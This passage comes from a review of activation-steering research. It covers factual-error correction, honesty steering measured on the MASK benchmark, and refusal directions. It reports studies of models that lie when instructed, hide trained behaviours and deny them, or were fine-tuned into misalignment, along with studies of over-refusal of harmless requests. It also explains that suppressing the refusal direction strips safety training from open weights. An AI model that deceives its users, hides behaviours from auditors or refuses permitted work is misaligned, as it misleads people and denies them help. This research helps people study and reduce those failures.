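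*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) offers a much stronger test because it focuses on questions that the model can answer. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer more than 10,000 medical exam questions ten times each, with written-out reasoning. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were correct, the wrong ones were not due to missing knowledge. These errors made up 31% of all wrong answers. A probe could distinguish them from other errors with an AUROC of 0.67, and from correct answers with an accuracy of up to 81.5%.

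Liu then steered the model on 1,273 new questions in 29 ways, varying the direction, layer, strength and number of directions, and none reliably raised accuracy. A vector specific to each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4), and a general correctness vector lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Unlike in Roy and colleagues' experiment, steering clearly had an effect, because 38–56% of answers changed in the three conditions where Liu checked, but the changes didn't favour the right option. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002, so steering only the questions with the clearest probe signal would not have helped either.

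Accuracy had room to improve, since taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised it by 7.4 points, though this took ten times the computation. Steering reproduced none of this improvement. A small neural network that edited the activation based on its current value raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. This is some evidence that a more flexible intervention can help, but it is one modest success after many attempts.

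Liu's explanation is that the direction for these errors overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer at all. About 88% of the vector lay along a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers, and ablating it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ablating random directions made almost no difference. A simpler explanation, which also fits most of the results, is that the activations at the end of a finished answer may reflect how well the reasoning went, so pushing them toward "correct" doesn't repair the reasoning. Vectors taken from before the answer avoid this problem, but in Liu's tests they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

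The probe was still useful for deciding when to trust the model. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers with the best probe scores, accuracy was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

### Using the activations to choose an answer

The strongest evidence that activations can improve accuracy comes from a method that reads them without changing them. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) ran a model on multiple-choice questions, pairing each question with every option in turn. They trained a small neural network on the activations to predict how far the model's probability for each option was from the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. They then used the predicted errors to adjust the probabilities.

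Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and the second is correct. The ideal corrections would be −0.40, +0.65, −0.15 and −0.10. If the network predicts −0.10, +0.15, −0.03 and −0.02, the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.08. The predicted corrections are far smaller than the ideal ones, but the correct option now has the highest probability.

The table gives the accuracy of CORAL and ITI, averaged over three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Miao and colleagues trained one network on the first two benchmarks and another on part of MMLU. They did no further training for the last four benchmarks.

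| Benchmark | No steering | ITI | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 58.5% | 58.5% | 73.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3% | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.8% | 59.5% | 64.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60.1% | 59.5% | 70.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.4% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 49.4% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47.2% | 29.0% | 49.1% |

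CORAL improved accuracy in every model on every benchmark. Miao and colleagues report average relative gains of 10% (about 6 percentage points) on the benchmarks used for training and 14% (about 8 points) on the others. The gains on the other benchmarks matter most, because a network that had learned only the quirks of its training questions would not have improved answers to science questions from another source.

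The gains vary widely, though, from 0.3 points for one model on CommonsenseQA to 17 for another on RACE. This may be partly because a model's probability for an option depends on the wording as well as on whether the option is correct. Where wording has a large influence, correcting for it can raise accuracy a lot without making the model better at the subject.

CORAL also needed 8,400 to 10,000 labelled questions, far more than low-shot steering uses, and it only works when someone supplies the answer options. It is closer to a separate judgement of the options than to steering. Similarly, Liu raised medical accuracy by 5.3 points by using a probe to pick the best of ten sampled answers, but adding vectors gave no improvement. When Miao and colleagues intervened on activations instead, using 128 features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many rarely active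 parts), accuracy fell by 0.12 points.

CORAL therefore contradicts the view that activations hold no usable information about correctness beyond what the model already expresses. But its comparison with ITI supports the finding that adding a fixed vector fails to correct factual errors.

### Which errors a fixed vector can reach

A fixed vector can't supply a fact the model never learned, so in those cases it can at most make the model guess less often.

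When the model has learned the fact, a fixed vector can help only if the errors have something in common. Let m be the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. The answer is wrong when m is negative, and for a small push v, steering changes m by about

v·g

where g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation. If g points in a similar direction for most questions, one vector can raise m for nearly all of them. If it points in unrelated directions, the same vector raises m on some questions and lowers it on others, and it spoils about as many answers as it corrects.

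TruthfulQA probably belongs to the favourable case. Its false answers tend to be popular and its true ones cautious, so steering away from popular claims helps on many questions. Errors on medical exam questions have no such pattern. One may involve an omitted symptom and another a mix-up between two drugs, so each needs a different correction. This would explain why Liu found no benefit even though the model usually had the knowledge to answer correctly.

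Factual errors other than misconceptions may also share a cause. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) found that disabling the parts of a model most important for creative writing improved its answers to factual questions substantially more than disabling random parts did. If a general tendency to invent things overrides facts the model has learned, a single intervention could reduce that tendency across many topics.

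The steering strength m also matters, because weak steering corrects an error only when the right answer was almost as likely as the wrong one, and strong steering damages the text. Sorting TruthfulQA errors by confidence, as Sadeghi and Becker did for PopQA, would show whether truthful steering corrects misconceptions that a model repeats every time or only these close cases.

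## Can steering stop a model from saying what it knows to be false?

The medical errors that Liu could not correct by steering were probably reasoning failures. A model can also state something false because of its prompt, for instance when a company tells it to reassure customers about a faulty product. In such cases the right answer is available, and steering only has to make the model give it.

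### Measuring honesty apart from knowledge

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test in which a model doesn't gain from knowing more facts. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
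2. Give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement, and record what it states.
3. Have a second language model extract the position taken in each answer, then compare the statement with the belief. If they differ, the example counts as a lie.

A model that is consistently wrong therefore still counts as honest. Ren and colleagues left out obviously fictional prompts, as well as prompts that present "new evidence", because new evidence could change the model's belief. The test covers only false statements, so a model can omit an awkward fact without penalty.

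Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic result in 86.4% of cases. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after each answer and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive answers.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0%). Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

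The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, which leaves a loophole like the one in TruthfulQA. Suppose a model tells the truth on 40 of 100 examples, evades on 20 and lies on 40, and so scores 60%. If steering turns 20 of the lies into evasions, the score rises to 80%, although the model tells the truth no more often. Examples where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies either. If the steered model also answers the neutral questions, steering could therefore raise the score by making the model's beliefs less consistent.

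Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama 2 more honest. One was a system prompt asking for honesty. The other, LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), builds the steering into the weights. It trains a small set of extra weights until the model's activations resemble those it has when prompted to be honest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised honesty by 12.2 points and LoRRA by 6.6. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised it by 8.8 points and LoRRA by 13.1.

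### Spreading the push over many layers

Most of the methods described so far add a vector at one layer. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the push over all of them. They computed a separate direction for each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, and added the direction at layer ℓ with strength

α = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

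This is a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on layer μ with width σ. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, the steering strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, 0.14 at layers 8 and 24, and almost zero at the first and last layers. The aim is to steer most strongly at the layers where the activations best separate abstract concepts.

Góral and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MASK. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Gaussian schedule raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0%. For three other models, the table compares the Gaussian schedule with steering at the best single layer.

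| Model | No steering | Single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |

Single-layer steering made both Qwen models less honest but worked best in Mistral. The schedule beat single-layer steering in six of seven models according to the paper's abstract, but in five according to its conclusion.

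Steering many layers can also increase the total steering strength. The strengths in the 32-layer example add up to about 10, whereas the best single-layer setting in Llama-3.1-8B had a strength of 2. To test whether the distribution matters when the total is fixed, Góral and colleagues also divided the same total strength at random, evenly over all layers, and evenly over a band around the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The bell curve did best in both models, so the distribution seems to matter. The bell curve also beat LoRRA in both.

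The size of the gains is less certain. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported results on the whole benchmark. If the gain on that quarter was 8 points larger than on the rest, it would raise the overall figure by 2 points. They also steered along the main axes of variation in the paired differences, which worked much worse than the mean difference in Im and Li's experiments. Single-layer steering might have been less erratic with a mean difference. The experiments concentrate on MASK, so they don't establish whether the steered models kept their other abilities.

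### Steering only the tokens below a boundary

A fixed vector also affects tokens that have nothing to do with lying. To avoid this, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) uses a probe to decide when to steer.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered under two system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each answer and trained a logistic regression probe to predict which instruction the model had received. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer.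 This is a much closer match than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, which may be why the probe direction steered well.

The probe also supplies a decision boundary, the point along the direction where it considers honest and dishonest equally likely. Suppose dishonest answers average 0 along the direction and honest ones 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 among the honest ones and a boundary at 2. For a token at position p and a steering strength a, the three rules are:

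- **Fixed push:** add a times the gap between the averages, so every token moves by 4a.
- **Target rule:** if p is below 2, move the token to 4 + 0.5a. Otherwise leave it alone.
- **Mirror rule:** if p is below 2, add 2a(2 − p). At a = 1, this moves the token to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary. Otherwise leave it alone.

In Llama, Herbster and colleagues settled on strengths of 4 for the fixed push, 36 for the target rule and 4 for the mirror rule. In the example, these would move tokens as follows:

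| Position before steering | Fixed push | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (clearly dishonest) | 15 | 22 | 23 |
| 1.9 (just below the boundary) | 17.9 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 3 (honest) | 19 | 3 | 3 |

All three can push activations far beyond the honest average of 4. The target rule and the mirror rule differ most just below the boundary, where the target rule makes a very large change and the mirror rule makes a small one.

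The first row of the next table gives an AI judge's score, from 0 to 100, for how fully the model disclosed its mistake in 112 new scenarios when told to hide it. MMLU is the general knowledge test from the previous section.

| Measure | No steering | Fixed push | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, Llama | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| MASK honesty, Llama | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
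| MASK honesty, Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| MMLU accuracy, Llama | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

All three rules raised MASK honesty by similar amounts, so the reason to use a boundary is to reduce side effects. In Llama, only the mirror rule reduced them. The target rule lowered MMLU scores by 16 points, more than the fixed push did. When a judge compared ordinary answers with those of the unsteered model, the judge preferred the target rule's answers only about 9% of the time and the mirror rule's about 42%, where 50% would mean no loss. Herbster and colleagues found that many neutral tokens in Llama fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the target rule moves them a long way needlessly. In Qwen, the target rule lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 points.

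Much of the effect on disclosure came from steering the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, disclosure in Llama reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the answer begins. If so, the vector may work partly by making the model disregard an instruction, which would not help against a model that deceives for another reason.

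### A misaligned model and a game of deception

Two further experiments involve deception that doesn't come only from an instruction to lie. In the first, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, narrow training that can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Its honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the original model's vector raised honesty to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule.

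The vector still worked after the fine-tuning, which suggests that the honesty direction had changed little. If so, a developer could compute a vector from a trusted version of a model and use it on later versions. But Herbster and colleagues tested only one fine-tuned model and did not repeat the experiment in Qwen. The 79.4% came from the rule that badly damaged the original Llama's general abilities, so the mirror rule, with 74.6%, looks like the better choice.

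The model became more honest but remained unsafe in other respects. Fine-tuning had raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered the rate only to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule.

The second experiment used Among Us, a game in which "impostors" must lie to the other players, the crewmates, to win. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither rule measurably harmed the model's abilities. But the target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score, so some of the rise to 95% may reflect impostors who played worse. The mirror rule's result is more convincing. The crewmates also won much more often with Qwen, where both rules had little effect on general ability.

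### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

A developer who can steer a model can usually also fine-tune it. Anthropic tested both methods in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (2025), using five settings where models make statements they internally represent as false. According to the study's summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, cutting dishonesty by about half. Herbster and colleagues put the reduction from steering in that study at 15%, compared with 60% in their own MASK experiment. They attribute the difference to their training scenarios and their search over layers. This is plausible, but the two studies used different tests.

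*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models that often give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, instead of training models to lie for the experiment. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. This matters because Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that many models built for such tests represent the truth they supposedly hide.

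The researchers chose 90 questions that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, answered especially badly, and had an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Their steering vector was the mean difference across 306 contrastive pairs about unrelated facts. On the ten questions they used for tuning, it gave honesty scores similar to those from a vector built from a single pair, in which the model either admits or denies that its instructions are deceptive.

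| Technique | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| System prompt asking for honest or accurate answers | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| 16 example answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Plain text completion | 62.9 | 34.8 |

Steering beat the system prompt in both models. It also beat fine-tuning in the larger model but was far behind it in the smaller one. The last technique drops the chat format and has the model continue a document that contrasts a "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI". It needs no access to activations, and it raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, from 15.3 to 82.6. Casademunt and colleagues did not steer the largest models because of their size.

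Some of these techniques may work by disrupting the habit of censorship instead of encouraging honesty. For example, filling the prompt with random chat answers made the models more truthful. Steering could work the same way, but adding random noise to the activations helped very little, so the steering direction probably matters.

### Does a steered model tell the truth or just confess?

In all 50 of Herbster and colleagues' training scenarios, the model had done something wrong and the honest answer was to admit it. The resulting vector could therefore represent admitting fault as much as telling the truth. A model steered with it might confess to deleting a file it never touched.

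MASK provides some evidence against this, because it compares each statement with the model's own belief, and a false confession would not bring the statement closer to the belief. In Llama, the gains were largest on facts the model knew or the prompt supplied. But the main results give only one honesty figure for each method, so they don't show how many lies became honest answers and how many became evasions.

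AuditBench tests confessions more directly. It trained models to have a particular hidden behaviour and deny it, then had an AI investigator try to identify the behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 83–91% of cases with Herbster and colleagues' steering as a tool, compared with 42–44% without steering. Random confessions would hardly have helped, so the steered models must have revealed real information. However, every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not show what a steered model says when it has none.

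Casademunt and colleagues ran that kind of check on fine-tuned models, not steered ones. They presented an answer to each model as its own and asked whether it contained anything inaccurate or biased. The table gives the share of answers for which the model responded "yes".

| Model answering the question | False answers | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 77.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for honesty | 77.3% | 55.1% |
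| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned for honesty | 76.1% | 50.0% |

In the larger model, honesty training doubled the number of confessions that followed truthful answers but did not increase the number that followed false ones. In the smaller model, it greatly increased justified confessions, but half of the truthful answers were still followed by an apparent admission. Some of these admissions may be reasonable, since the question also covered bias and a truthful answer could omit some facts. Even so, training a model to be candid can make its confessions less informative.

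When its own answers were presented as another model's work, the original Qwen3-32B gave better results without any training, flagging 80.9% of the false answers and only 8.3% of the truthful ones. Herbster and colleagues could similarly test their vector by adding scenarios in which the model made no mistake and counting how often the steered model admits to one.

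## Is refusal controlled by one direction, and can it be adjusted selectively?

Strong steering toward truth can make a model decline questions it could have answered, but developers also steer refusal on purpose. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the training often makes them refuse harmless ones too, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering could in principle remove these mistaken refusals without removing warranted ones, or add refusals to a model that gives too few. Either would be easier if warranted and mistaken refusals came from separate mechanisms rather than a single one.

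### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

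Suppressing the same direction largely stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Anyone who can modify a model's computation can therefore undo its refusal training, so a company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on that training to prevent misuse. The company has to decide whether to publish the weights based on what the model could do if it never refused.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that a single direction controls refusal. Their experiments show that adding one direction is enough to cause refusals, and that refusals largely depend on it. But other directions may have the same effect, either because they overlap with the first or because later layers turn a change along one into a change along the other. The experiments also covered only refusals of harmful requests, and models refuse for many other reasons.

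### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds involved requests for hate speech, help with crimes or unqualified professional advice. Others involved requests that lacked necessary information, required abilities the model doesn't have, or treated it as a human being. One direction came from harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of the relevant kind and on 32 harmless prompts.

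In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and several were almost at right angles. The directions for harmful content were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model answered 200 test prompts, 100 that called for a refusal and 100 that were harmless. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B.

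| Direction added | Refused when it should | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 100% | 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 92% | 90% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 88% | 85% |
| Incomplete requests | 65% | 70% |

Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, the models handled between 47.5% and 53.5% of prompts correctly, so no direction made them much better at telling the two kinds apart. Joad and colleagues found the same parallel rise with weaker steering, so it wasn't just a result of steering so strongly that a model refuses everything.

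The directions differed more in how they made a model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals emphasising that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several of the directions for harmful content produced moral judgements or warnings about the law.

Different directions can have the same main effect if they share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of the shared component and one of its own, and that all these components are equally long and at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared component. Adding a vector of length 10 along any of the directions moves the activation by 7.1 along the shared component. If that component triggers refusals, all the directions will trigger them, and their own components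 may affect the wording.

But the shared component may not represent refusal itself. For 10 of the 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues computed the direction by subtracting an average for harmless prompts from the same pool. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the harmless average formed an equilateral triangle, the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 just because they start from the same point. Their shared component would then be a movement away from ordinary requests. Steering shows that this movement leads to refusals, but the cosines alone don't show that the model has a common "refuse" signal.

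Better evidence for a common signal comes from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each rarely active. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features that were active across kinds of refusal, and many specific to one or a few kinds. Directions that each combined ten refusal features also caused refusals, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

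However, these directions were less uniform. In Llama, the direction for help with crimes led the model to refuse 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of those that called for a refusal. Removing the safety direction also left in place about 30–50% of refusals for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. Refusals therefore seem to share a common component, but some also depend on others.

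### Cones of refusal directions

All of these directions are mean differences or combinations of existing features. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal and have little effect on answers to harmless requests. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

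r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and the multipliers λ are zero or positive. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), for example, the cone includes (3, 1) and (1, 1) but not (1, −1), which would subtract one refusal direction from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

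Perpendicular directions may still be parts of the same mechanism. Removing one at an early layer can change how strongly the other appears at a later layer, because the layers in between combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where intervening on one leaves the others unaffected. They found several that met this stricter condition and still controlled refusal, which is stronger evidence against a single mechanism than low cosine similarity is.

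The optimised directions also worked better on XSTest, a benchmark that combines harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. At any given rate of over-refusal, models steered with these directions refused more of the harmful requests than models steered with the mean difference. Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off for mean differences from different kinds of refusal, but these results show that finding the direction in a different way can improve it.

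In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions a developer needs to control refusal. They defined the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably cause it when added and suppress it when removed. Each extra direction should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

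One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and adding more had little further effect. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' finding. It is also consistent with cones of refusal directions, because several directions may each control refusal on their own, and a developer would then need only one of them.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result for refusals of harmless requests, such as a question about nuclear fission when the system prompt tells the model to decline everything. They computed directions for these refusals from 200 pairs of refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions, but even five directions did not give reliable control. Removing them hardly affected refusals in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Using the direction for safety refusals did little to stop these refusals either.

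For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues read the activations at the end of a request, before the model had answered, but for general refusals they read them at the end of a finished answer. This weakens the comparison, because Ye and colleagues had found that vectors steer far better when they come from just before the behaviour starts. The general directions may have failed partly for this reason, and a fair test would use activations from the same position for both. But this problem doesn't affect the safety direction's failure on general refusals, which suggests that models refuse harmful requests and follow an instruction to refuse in at least partly different ways.

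### Recognising harm and refusing

The yoga example suggests that the refusal direction contains more than a tendency to decline, since the steered model also described yoga as dangerous. This is likely because the direction is the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions. Chat models refuse most of the harmful ones and answer most of the harmless ones, so the difference can't separate recognizing harm from refusing.

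In a simplified example, an activation has one number for harmfulness and one for refusal. A harmful request that the model refuses gives (1, 1), and a harmless request that it answers gives (0, 0), so the mean difference between them is (1, 1). To separate harmfulness from refusal, we also need a harmless request that the model refuses, (0, 1), and a harmful one that it answers, (1, 0). With all four examples, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is (1, 0), and the mean difference between refused and answered requests is (0, 1).

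Real models seem to keep the signals for detecting harm and refusing at least partly separate. According to Joad and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found signs that models may represent harmfulness by the time they reach the last token of the user's request, before they start forming an answer. Joad and colleagues also cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who identified one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal, and Yeo and colleagues (2025), who found separate sets of features for the two.

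This distinction is important for reducing over-refusal. A model might represent a request to discuss a prop knife as harmless and still refuse, perhaps because the word "knife" appeared in many refused requests during training. Weakening the refusal signal on requests that the model represents as harmless could fix this without affecting warranted refusals. It would not help if the model refused because it mistook the request for a harmful one, since the error would then be in the harmfulness signal that the adjustment relies on.

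### How steering produces a refusal

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of refusal vectors through three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In two of the models, they compared the mean-difference vector with two vectors trained to change the model's answers. Within each model, the cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10–0.42.

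Information flows between a model's components along connections, which number about 8,800 in the smallest of these models and 196,000 in the largest. Cheng and colleagues ran the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the next token. They then kept the steered values on the most important connections and reset the others to their unsteered values. About 8–11% of the connections were enough to preserve 85% of the steering effect.

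The sets of connections that the different vectors relied on overlapped by roughly 90%, and the set found for one vector also carried most of the effect of another. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect. Directions that look quite different can therefore cause refusals through the same later components, which would help explain why Joad and colleagues saw such similar effects.

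Within those components, steering could change either how much weight the attention heads give each token or what information they copy from it. When Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.8% of its effect on average. It lost 64% when they froze the copied information instead.

The attention weights may matter so little because the method adds the same vector s to every token, and a head's weights always sum to one. A head that gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 copies 0.7s + 0.3s = s, and a head with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 also copies s. Apart from the effects of normalisation, the steering vector passes through the head in the same way whatever its weights.

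Cheng and colleagues also calculated how each head transforms the steering vector and which words the result makes more likely. In Gemma, one head's output made words like "forbidden" more likely for all three vectors. Other heads did the same for words such as "never", "malignant" and "sickening", so the vectors seem to activate both refusal and harmfulness. Another head counteracted the steering by making harm-related words less likely.

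These findings cover one behaviour at one layer in each model. Refusal is unusually easy to steer, and concepts that models represent less clearly may not have such a compact circuit.

### Steering only when a request matches

A fixed refusal vector affects harmless and harmful requests alike. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a second vector that decides when to use the first. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), has four steps:

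1. Compute a condition vector c from prompts of the kind that the model should refuse and prompts of other kinds.
2. Compute a refusal vector v from harmless instructions followed by typical openings, such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me".
3. Project the activation h for a new prompt onto c, and measure the cosine between h and its projection.
4. If the cosine is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, add the refusal vector. Otherwise leave the model alone.

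The formula is the usual one for additive steering with a switch f, which is either 0 or 1:

h' = h + f·a·v

If the condition vector c is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.6. An activation of (1, 4) has the projection (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.24. If CAST steers when the cosine is above 0.5, it would steer only the first. Prompts that should be refused can also have the lower similarity, so Lee and colleagues used the training data to search for the best layer, the best threshold and the side of the threshold on which to steer.

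They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the share that three models refused.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, which had more extensive safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore brought models with weak safeguards to similar refusal rates without retraining them.

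The two groups of prompts were easy to tell apart, though, because the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. The test shows that CAST can avoid refusing everyday requests, but gives little evidence about how it handles requests like the one for a prop knife. Lee and colleagues also computed the condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts, far more than low-shot steering would use, although performance levelled off quickly as they added data.

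Developers can combine several condition vectors into rules, such as refusing a prompt if it contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. Lee and colleagues found that this also worked on subjects they had not used to compute the vectors, including gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted subject was easy to distinguish from the rest. Legal questions resemble other requests more than hate speech does, so a rule based on them was less reliable.

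### When the switch fails

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested CAST again on six Llama and Gemma models and five categories of request. Unconditional steering made the models refuse 22–68% of harmless prompts. CAST usually reduced this rate, but its results varied widely.

| Model and category | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
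|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hate speech | 90.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, crime | 65.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sexual content | 9.8% | 0.6% |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures for crime are the same as with unconditional steering, so the condition vector apparently triggered steering on every prompt. For sexual content in Llama-3.2-3B, it seems to have hardly triggered steering at all. A good refusal vector is of little use if the condition vector can't identify the right requests, and a developer would have to check this separately for each model and category.

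Kasliwal and colleagues propose changing the weights instead. They first identify the weights that matter most for refusing a category, which make up less than 5% of the model. They then train two copies of the model on the same prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only those weights. Finally, they add the difference between the copies to the original model. This resembles steering with a mean difference, but uses weights instead of activations. It requires training, but no extra computation when the model runs.

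Across all 30 combinations of model and category, the edited models refused between 0.6% and 12.8% of harmless prompts. For crime in Llama-3.1-8B, restricting the edit to the right weights cut refusals of harmless prompts from 15.4% to 2.6%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. CAST did equally well on this example without any training, and the main advantage of the weight edit was that it failed less badly elsewhere. The edit still had little effect in some cases. For example, Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2% of the health requests it was supposed to refuse.

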